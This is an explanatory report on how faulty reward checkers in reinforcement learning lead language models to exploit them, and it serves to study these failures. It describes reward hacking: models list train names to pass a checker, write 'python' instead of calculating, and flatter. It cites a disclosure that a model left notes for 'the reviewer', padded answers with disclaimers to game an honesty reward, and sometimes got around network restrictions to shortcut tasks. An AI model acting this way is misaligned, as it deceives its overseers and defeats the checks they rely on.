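To test this, Li and colleagues used a policy small enough to compute every probability exactly. Their 64 prompts ask for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and a response is any two-digit string from 00 to 99. The policy, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, starts out 44% accurate, with an average error share of 12.8%. On every prompt, the checker accepts the correct answer and one of the 99 wrong strings. The researchers varied only how many prompts share the same wrong string, from one to all 64, so the checker is equally inaccurate throughout by the usual measure.

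After training, the error share averaged 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong string and 16.0% when all 64 had the same one. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The ten runs with the same wrong string ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, so they don't establish that training amplifies shared errors. The increase was clearer in other settings. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of a universal error rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. With GRPO it rose by 66 points. With plain gradient descent it reached 100%, which left accuracy at zero.

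The researchers then gave each prompt its own copy of the network, so the prompts shared nothing. The number of prompts with the same wrong string no longer affected accuracy, which stayed at 95.9% with a universal error.

A KL penalty was not a reliable defense. It keeps the policy close to the starting model's mix of correct responses and errors, which hurts when training would otherwise have reduced the errors. When each prompt had a different wrong string, a penalty of β = 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

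In the same experiment, Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a checker that accepted two errors on every prompt, one common to all 64 prompts and one particular to each. One repair removed the common error and the other removed the 64 particular ones, so each eliminated one accepted error per prompt. At the higher learning rate, removing the common error left the trained policy 38 points more accurate than removing the particular ones did (95% interval 22 to 55). At the lower rate, the gap was 8 points. The checker's reward was at least 97% in every case, so an engineer who watched only the reward would not have known which repair was better.

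The policy in these experiments is tiny, and the researchers planted the errors. A shared error here is the same string, whereas in a language model it would more often be the same flawed method, such as guessing from the form of the question.

### When accuracy falls while reward rises

A growing error share does not always make the policy less accurate, because the acceptance rate is usually growing too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does. If the checker never rejects a correct response, accuracy is the acceptance rate times (1 − error share), so it falls whenever

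acceptance rate × growth in error share > (1 − error share) × growth in acceptance rate

In the example, the acceptance rate is 25% and the error share is 20%. If acceptance rises by one point, accuracy falls only if the error share passes 23%. If acceptance starts at 90% instead, the same one-point rise lowers accuracy if the error share reaches 21%. Late in training, when acceptance has little room to rise, a small increase in the error share therefore outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

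Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for the error share to grow at all. Let g, h and n be the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. With q as the error share, it grows when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share. The first term, leakage, is positive when changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones favor errors even more.

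If the three groups were single responses with their own parameters, leakage would be −1 and the squared distance 2. The condition would then be q > 1/2, so errors would spread only if they already outnumbered correct responses. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for separate parameters. In a real network, leakage can be less negative or positive, so errors can spread even when they are a minority. As their share grows, the second term strengthens.

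The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

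### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that nothing recorded during such a run could have exposed the problem, even if the record included every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Their proof compares two worlds with the same checker, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are errors. Training uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so the records are statistically identical. Any monitor that relies on these records must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both.

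Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help to identify them. Any rule that uses only the record to label accepted responses as right or wrong will, in some possible world, mislabel a given response at least half the time. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses, because swapping the labels "correct" and "error" on accepted responses leaves the record unchanged but makes a helpful adjustment harmful. A KL penalty cannot guarantee this either, since it uses only the policy and its starting point.

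These results rule out guarantees, but they still allow informed guesses. Anyone who reads a response consisting of a single colon knows that it does not answer the question. Reading the response counts as an audit because the reader is using knowledge from outside the record.

The proof concerns 0/1 rewards, but its argument applies to any reward that a fixed rule computes from the prompt and the response, including the score from a frozen preference model. The scores would be the same whether or not the model's high-scoring responses were good, so, as with a checker, a record of the scores can't show whether they are. The preference model's record is even less informative in one respect. If a checker never rejects correct responses, every response it rejects is wrong, but a low preference score doesn't prove that a response is bad.

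Two practical differences favor preference models. The comparisons used to train them include people's judgments of responses, so a record with those comparisons has some information about quality. But most of the comparisons cover the starting model's responses, not the unusual ones that appear later. The proof's assumption no longer holds if a team collects new comparisons during training or revises its tests after reading the responses that passed. Graded scores also help auditors decide which responses to inspect, as in Wang and colleagues' targeted audits, whereas a single checker gives every passing response the same score of 1.

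Moya and colleagues correct the training using audits, which check whether accepted responses are correct. Their method finds the parameter change that would make the audited errors less likely, then removes any part of it that would alter the growth of the overall acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is the combined probability of correct responses and accepted errors, so any probability the correction takes from the errors goes to correct responses. On the digit task, auditing every accepted response raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%.

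The mathematical guarantee is narrower than this result. It applies only when the audits cover every error the policy makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward. The audits on the digit task were also free and perfectly accurate, because a program could compute the right sequence.

### Naming the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in released models that can get past the checker on every prompt of the same kind. Each of the paper's 1,000 tasks describes a set of trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be worded in several ways, so the checker tests only whether the rule assigns the right direction to each train. A response can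 therefore pass by listing each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", and so on.

To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same response again. A rule about red cars still works when train 0 becomes train 7, but a list of train names does not. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the one with new names.

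| Model | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on 250 hard tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
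| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Some of the shortcuts were plain lists. Others looked like general rules, for example that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars. More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks, which suggests that the model mostly resorts to listing when it cannot find a rule. With greater reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts, but it also produced more than five times as many real solutions on hard tasks.

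Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR. The results from released models support this only loosely, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3, which did go through RLVR, took no shortcuts. The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer.

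Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these tasks for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. For the copy trained with the original checker, the scores from the two checkers agreed until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the score under renaming leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The copy trained with the renaming checker showed almost no gap. The first copy exploited the original checker even though that checker was an exact program, like the scorers in the experiment with access rules.

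### Noise that averages out

Other studies find that RLVR works well with an inaccurate checker. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a checker that makes mistakes at random, and shows that the direction of learning depends on whether the checker accepts a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones. If it does, wrong responses gradually die out, and the mistakes only slow the process. If the two shares are equal, the policy learns nothing, and if the share is larger for wrong responses, they take over.

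The worked example had a different result because its checker always accepts the same errors. A fifth of the final responses there were errors, although the checker accepted only 5 of every 80 wrong responses, or 6.25%. If it instead accepted each wrong response with a probability of 6.25%, drawn afresh each time, wrong responses would receive an average reward of 0.0625 and correct ones a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the optimal policy's responses would then be correct, rather than 80%.

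Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random checker mistakes affect training on short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to flip every test result for the whole group of responses. Without noise, Qwen3 8B reached an average score of 0.890, up from about 0.49 before training. With 20% of groups flipped, its score was within one point of that, and with 30% it was about two points lower. At 40% and above, it dropped sharply. The margins of error allow somewhat larger losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

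Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one, or 60% of it at 20% noise. On average, the update is still in the right direction, but weaker. Flipping the rewards of individual responses does more harm because it can scramble the ranking within a group. At 10% noise, individual flips lowered Qwen's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while whole-group flips lowered it to 0.891.

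Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, scored 72% on MATH-500, only 4 points below its score without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner and colleagues note that their artificial noise does not model persistent blind spots. They also trained two copies of Qwen3 8B, each with a different model judge that predicted whether the code would pass its tests. The copy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. The copy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined, even as the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from a single run.

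### A preregistered test of leaky test suites

Ordinary unit tests have persistent blind spots, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how these blind spots affect training, with the design and main criteria fixed before there were any results. One group of runs used the original tests for 250 Python tasks, about three per task. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each group had five runs, and each run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps using GRPO with no KL penalty.

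The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the models trained with the strict tests were only 0.2 points better than those trained with the weak tests, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests more over time. Programs that failed the strict tests made up about 15% of rewarded responses both early and late in training. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no increase, although the analysis could have missed a modest rise in one of them.

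The errors were already there before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how often the weak tests passed a program that the strict tests failed. These rates predicted which tasks would later reward errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fresh samples from the untrained models contained the same characteristic wrong outputs. This matches the filter formula's prediction that training carries over the starting model's errors without adding to them.

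An audit of all 2,821 rewarded responses that failed the strict tests found that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the strict tests or the conditions they ran under. Zhang does not claim that the result holds beyond small models and short programs.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

Gupta and Joshi explain these conflicting results by arguing that the harm depends more on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it than on how often the checker errs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, introducing one specific fault at a time into an otherwise perfect checker.

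| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
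| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two keywords had such different effects because they tended to appear in different kinds of response. A response that opens with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic properly. Once every response contained "Certainly", all rewards were equal and learning stopped, but the policy kept what it had learned. Responses containing "python" tended to include a short program followed by an invented output, so rewarding the word trained the policy to stop calculating. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% with the "python" fault and 85.6% with a faultless checker.

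In further runs with other trigger phrases, training collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and tended to appear in worse-than-average responses. A rare phrase that tended to appear in worse responses usually faded away, because correct answers earned the same reward without it. The checker's average error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained model performed. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that only answers on one side of the right number passed, the checker made fewer mistakes but the trained model was worse. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

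Policies get around wrongful rejections more easily. When a checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them. Both then learned the arithmetic.

Li and colleagues propose that the number of prompts on which an error is rewarded also explains some of the disagreement. The gaps in Zhang's test suites differ from task to task, so no single habit exploits many of them. By contrast, listing train names passes the check on every train task, and the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run accepted the same stock openers, such as "Thought process:", across questions. Nobody has measured this effect in a full-sized language model, and the studies also differ in model size, task and length of training. Helff and colleagues' gap appeared only after 250 steps, so a shorter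 run would not have shown it.

If the hypothesis is right, it also suggests why preference models are so easy to overoptimize. One preference model scores every prompt, so if it overrates long answers or confident detail, the policy can exploit that flaw on almost every prompt. Unit tests are separate for each task, and their gaps vary more from one task to the next. But a programmed reward can also have a flaw that all its tasks share, as the train checker did, and a model judge has the same problem as a preference model, so the difference does not depend simply on whether the reward is learned or programmed.

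### How the two failures compare

When a preference model is optimized, true quality usually rises smoothly to a broad peak and then declines. Engineers can estimate the peak from smaller runs and stop near it. Checkers have no standard curve. True accuracy may keep rising, level off, or diverge from the reward after hundreds of steps of real progress. The outcome can also differ between runs of the same setup. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a yes-or-no judge in which five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. A checker with scattered faults allows much longer training than a preference model, but a successful short run is a less reliable guide to a longer one.

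Reward scores alone don't expose the errors in either method, but some errors are easier for people to spot than others. Padding and flattery develop gradually, and an attentive reader may notice them without checking any facts, although people disagree about when an answer has become too long or too agreeable. Some wrong answers that a checker accepts are just as obvious, like a lone colon. Others look correct, such as a function that returns the wrong median only for lists of even length. Someone who suspects such an error can usually confirm it or rule it out by running the program on another input. This takes care, because more than half of the apparent errors in Zhang's audit were not caused by the model.

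Checkers are also easier to repair than preference models once engineers know what is wrong. Renaming the trains closed the gap in Helff and colleagues' checker. In Zhang's study, 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the rewarded errors. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated method repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. More comparisons make a preference model better on average, but they may not fix a particular weakness.

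Repairs made during training are harder. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some steps. Doing this on one step in ten restored most of the lost progress in cases where accuracy had leveled off. With the "python" fault, the policy still collapsed when one step in ten used the perfect checker, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

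## Where human judgment enters when a program gives the reward

Someone has to know what a task was meant to achieve before they can call a checker's verdict an error. People supply that knowledge under both kinds of reward, but at different times. In RLHF, a labeler compares two finished responses and picks the better one. In RLVR, someone defines success before the policy writes anything, and a program applies that definition to every response.

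A labeler who skims a program may miss that it returns the wrong median for lists of even length, but can give credit to a good solution that nobody expected. Someone writing tests can consider each task carefully, but has to think of even-length lists in advance. One careless comparison has little effect because it is among hundreds of thousands, while one bad test gives the wrong reward to every response it was supposed to catch.

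Both methods rely on more than one kind of judgment. RLHF developers choose prompts and write labeling instructions in advance, and RLVR developers read some of the policy's responses afterward.

### One coding task from idea to reward

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the models' training data in enough detail to follow a single task. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and it comes from AceCoder, one of the public collections of programming problems the team used.

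| Decision | What happens to the task | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | The team takes it from AceCoder | People choose the collection |
| Wording it | GPT-4.1 rewrites the description to specify the function's name and inputs | A model, following people's instructions |
| Setting the reference solution | GPT-4.1 writes one, with the original solution as a guide if there is one | A model |
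| Writing the tests | GPT-4.1 writes them | A model |
| Filtering for quality | The task stays if the reference solution passes more than 80% of the tests, and a program deletes the tests it fails | People set the threshold |
| Filtering for difficulty | The task goes if the starting model solves it in more than 62.5% of eight attempts | People set the threshold |
| Setting the reward | The policy earns 1 for passing every test, or a share of 1 for passing some | People try both rules |
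| Weighting | Coding makes up 22% of the prompts | People, guided by trial runs |

Nobody has to look at this particular task at any point. People set the rules, and GPT-4.1 supplies the content.

The quality filter is a reasonable rule, but it can keep a task whose reference solution is wrong. Suppose GPT-4.1's reference solution has the familiar bug and returns the middle element of the sorted list. GPT-4.1 then writes ten correct tests, nine with lists of odd length and one with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5. The reference solution passes 90% of the tests, so the task stays. The program deletes the test that the solution failed, the only one that could expose the bug. The checker then gives full reward to programs with the same bug. If two of the ten tests had used lists of even length, the solution would have passed exactly 80%, and the filter would have dropped the task.

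The difficulty filter can make the problem of faulty tests worse. If a task's tests wrongly reject many correct programs, the starting model rarely passes them, so the task looks hard and the filter keeps it. A task that no program can pass does no harm, because every attempt gets the same reward and there is no update. But if the only way to pass is to cheat, and the policy occasionally does, the update will favor cheating.

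The team used more direct human judgment to set the datasets' weights. It trained on individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, compared the effects on benchmarks, and gave mathematics and instruction following slightly more weight because they seemed to help most. It halved the share of eight kinds of mathematics problem that the model especially struggled with. A few fictional characters from users' role-playing games appeared very often in the conversational prompts, one of them 1,284 times. A checker could not determine how much role-play a model should practice, so the team made that judgment itself and capped each character at ten appearances.

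### How many human comparisons remain

InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million human comparisons. Olmo 3's preference data is similar in size, but people did not rank the responses.

| Model | What ranked the responses | Preference data | Prompts used in reinforcement learning | What gave the reward |
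|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | People | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 31,000 | Preference model |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | A rule that the larger model's response wins | 200,000 pairs | 104,869 | Checkers for 80% of prompts, a model judge for 20% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Mostly the same rule and GPT-4.1 | 260,000 pairs | 171,950 | Checkers for 71%, a model judge for 29% |

Before reinforcement learning begins, the Olmo team trains its models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but works without a separate preference model. It uses the policy's own probabilities to give each response a score of β × log(π/π₀), which the Olmo team divides by the response's length. Training widens the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's.

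For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred response always comes from Qwen3 32B and the other from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size. No person or model compares the two. The team had found that training Olmo to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but training it to prefer those same responses over much weaker ones made it better. Preference training was a substantial part of the recipe even for this reasoning model. On the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, the 32-billion-parameter version's score rose from 66.2% to 70.7% with preference training (DPO), then to 72.5% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 78.1% when that run was extended to 2,300 steps.

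Assuming that the larger model's response is better is a judgment made in advance, and it had the side effect of making the trained model more flattering. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users in a flattering way. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on pairs ranked only by model size produced more flattery than training on pairs judged only by GPT.

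Other published recipes mix the two kinds of training while using few human comparisons. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes preference data for about 367,000 prompts, with GPT-4o rating the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on preference scores only at the end, and the comparisons for helpfulness came from another DeepSeek model. Companies that sell access to their models publish less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says crowd workers still help improve the company's models by choosing between responses, but gives no number.

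Even preference training now relies less on human labelers. Whether people judge responses is a separate choice from whether a checker gives the reward. A developer could use a preference model and employ no labelers, or use checkers and employ many people to write the tests.

### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that human judgment holds AI back when experts rate an action without seeing its effects. They call this prejudgment. For example, an expert might approve a cake recipe that nobody has baked. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgment usually puts a firm limit on what a system can learn, because raters won't reward a strategy whose merits they don't see.

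They want rewards grounded in the environment instead. A health assistant's reward could depend on a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor's on exam results, and a materials science system's on a material's measured strength. People can still give grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as by eating a cake and saying whether it was good.

Their best example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The checker only had to check whether a proof was valid, not whether its strategy was promising, so people's taste in proofs did not limit what the system could discover.

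Ordinary preference training probably has a higher ceiling than Silver and Sutton suggest, because people can often recognize good work that they could not produce. Automatic checking can also have a ceiling. A mathematics checker that compares answers with stored ones can only use problems that a person or model has already solved.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single measured quantity would make a poor goal for a general assistant. They propose a reward that users can guide, computed by a neural network from the system's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's reports of satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network. Measured signals would supply the day-to-day reward, while a small amount of user feedback could direct a large amount of learning by determining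 which signals count.

Such a network would have to decide, for instance, whether an extra 3,000 steps is worth half an hour less sleep. Heart-rate data cannot settle this, because it depends on what the user wants. The proposal therefore keeps human judgment at the top level but requires it less often.

Using satisfaction reports to shape the reward also brings back a problem from RLHF, because anything that improves the reports raises the reward, whether or not the user is better off. A fitness assistant could get better reports by making its plan easier and praising the user more, or by playing down a bad result. As the system becomes more capable, it gains more ways to influence what the user reports. The thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update had this weakness, and users liked the flattering model at first.

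Silver and Sutton answer that the reward can change over time, so that feedback identifies and corrects misalignment. This is a good answer for mistakes that users notice and can undo; for example, someone who sleeps badly for a month can report it. It is weaker when the system has influenced the feedback, because the correction then depends on the same unreliable reports, and when the harm is irreversible, because the correction comes too late.

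### A test suite that expects one particular solution

Unit tests seem to fit Silver and Sutton's proposal well, because the checker runs the program and checks what it does, so no expert has to guess whether the code would work. But running a program has many consequences, and someone has to choose which ones to check.

A task from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems from public Python projects, shows how much that choice can matter. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and must change the project's code. The change passes only if it satisfies hidden tests, including tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix.

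In the task pylint-4551, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. According to the task description, the hints should appear in the diagrams. The original programmer's solution added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that the description never mentions this function. A model could make every diagram correct but give its function a different name, and it would fail with an import error before any diagram was checked.

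Here the judgment made in advance limits the solution more than a human rater would. A programmer who opened the finished diagram would see the type hints and accept the solution. The tests reject it because they require one person's way of solving the problem. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that an import error is a badly chosen consequence, and that a grounded reward would depend on the diagram. But they would then be conceding that execution alone does not ground a reward in the result people want.

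Olmo 3's pipeline avoids this fault by putting the function's name in the prompt, but people or models must then decide more of the design before the policy starts.

### What audits of coding tests found

People had already checked SWE-bench Verified extensively. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that the original set had overly specific tests and vague problem descriptions. OpenAI then had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

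In February 2026, the company published an audit of 138 of these problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the whole set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, as in pylint-4551. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

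OpenAI also found that such tests can reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that its description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that the Django web framework had introduced `edit_only` around version 4.1. If developers used that task's tests as a training reward, they would favor a policy that had memorized details of the original project over one that solved the stated problem differently.

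OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 faulty tasks, and a separate review by engineers, five per task, identified 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents' review found in 4.1%.

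By then, models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this set. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails fewer than 20% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. A high pass rate therefore does not mean the tests are sound.

These audits examined tests used to measure models rather than train them, so fault rates may differ in training data. The first audit also chose problems that were hard for o3, which are more likely to have faults. Still, the SWE-bench Verified reviews included more than 5,000 expert judgments before release and at least 800 afterward for 500 tasks. Developers are unlikely to give that much attention to every task in a training set of 100,000. OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the tests' original purpose, which was to confirm one specific change while programmers were discussing it and could ask each other what they meant.

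### Testing the checker before training

Engineers can find some faults in a checker without training a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see where it breaks. The method generates responses designed to fool a checker, runs them through both that checker and a stricter one, and lists every response that only the first accepts.

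Ray demonstrated it on small checkers with deliberate bugs. They accepted 83% of wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 56% of wrong programs, and 87% of faulty tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). These rates depend on the planted bugs, so they are weak evidence about the checkers companies use. The effect of each successive repair is more informative. One mathematics checker used the first number anywhere in the response and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Rejecting responses with contradictory final answers made no further difference, and comparing the numbers exactly eliminated the remaining errors.

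Ray also tried the method on math-verify, an existing open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 responses that counted as wrong. Each of the 10 mentioned the right number in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Whether these are errors depends on what the developer wants. A teacher might accept them, but a developer would not if they worried that policies would get credit by listing several numbers. Fuzzing finds the cases where two rules disagree, but a person still has to decide which rule is right.

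### Anthropic's rollback

Faults that are found only after training starts waste more work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed on August 31 that the company had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic does not specify whether a program or a model judge gave that reward. In either case, someone had decided in advance what would count as honesty, and the model found an easier way to meet those criteria.

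The company went back to a version of the model from before it learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed training. But by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

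Human review was one of the weak points. An automated monitor flagged suspicious environments, and a person made the final decision. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. At the end of August, the company was still tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Some mistakes concern the input to the reward. Anthropic tries to keep its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, out of this input, because training on that reasoning could teach a model to hide it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of Mythos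 Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood speculates that someone who inspected the exact input to the reward in 100 random episodes would probably have caught it.

Small human audits are good at catching common faults, provided the reader knows what to look for, but nearly useless for rare ones. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that 100 random episodes include none is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. An earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including one.

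### Reading what the policy writes

Anthropic looks for rare faults by having models read the responses before people do. For Mythos Preview, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during the run. The review found that Mythos Preview had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. It succeeded in about 0.01%, downloading data from the internet that let it shortcut the task. A person reading transcripts at random would have to read about 10,000 to expect to find one successful attempt.

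In a later and larger search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, after Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first pass had flagged. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours. But the search was for unauthorized access, so a transcript in which the policy passed a faulty test would not have stood out.

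Developers who use checkers still have to read transcripts, because the checker's verdicts alone don't show which accepted responses are wrong. This takes the same kind of judgment that RLHF started with, in which someone reads a finished response and decides whether it is good. In RLHF, a labeler's choice feeds directly into the reward, whereas a researcher who finds a problem in a transcript has to repair the environment and may have to throw away several days of training.

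### Removed, reduced or moved

Checkers have mainly changed where human judgment enters training, though they have also removed some of it. People compare far fewer individual responses than they did for InstructGPT, but part of that reduction came from having models rank responses, which developers also do in preference training. The decisions people still make have wider effects. For example, the threshold in Olmo 3's quality filter affected thousands of tasks, while a labeler's choice concerned two responses. Other models now do much of the detailed work, such as writing tests and reading transcripts, and their own training included human preferences.

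Replacing labelers with tests written in advance changes which mistakes are likely. With labelers, the main danger is that they approve of something that only looks good. Tests can misjudge solutions that nobody foresaw, giving no reward to a good one or full reward to a bad one until someone reads it.

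## What disappears from training when the preference model is removed

A labeler comparing two responses may prefer a clear, polite answer to a muddled one with the same content, even if the labeling instructions never mention clarity or politeness. A preference model trained on such choices learns to predict them, so its score covers qualities that nobody listed, whereas a checker scores only what its programmers wrote down.

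A developer who replaces a preference model with a checker also loses two limitations that served as safeguards. Preference models read only text, so a policy could exploit them only by changing what it wrote. Policies also learned to exploit them so quickly that, as Karpathy argued, developers had to keep training runs short.

### Readability, tone and safety

A quality that the checker ignores can stay the same or drift. Suppose one in ten of a starting model's responses to a math problem mixes two languages. If mixed responses are correct as often as the others, the formula for the optimal policy leaves their share at 10%, because it multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. If mixed responses are correct 60% of the time and the others 50%, their share rises to 0.06/0.51, or 11.8%. Real training can change the share much more than the formula does, because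 a small advantage on every prompt pushes the shared parameters in the same direction.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained without a preference model, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought and followed its reasoning with only a final answer, not a readable solution. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the mixing came from pretraining data that was mostly in those two languages. R1-Zero also skipped the usual stage of imitating good responses, so the missing preference model was only one possible cause of its poor style.

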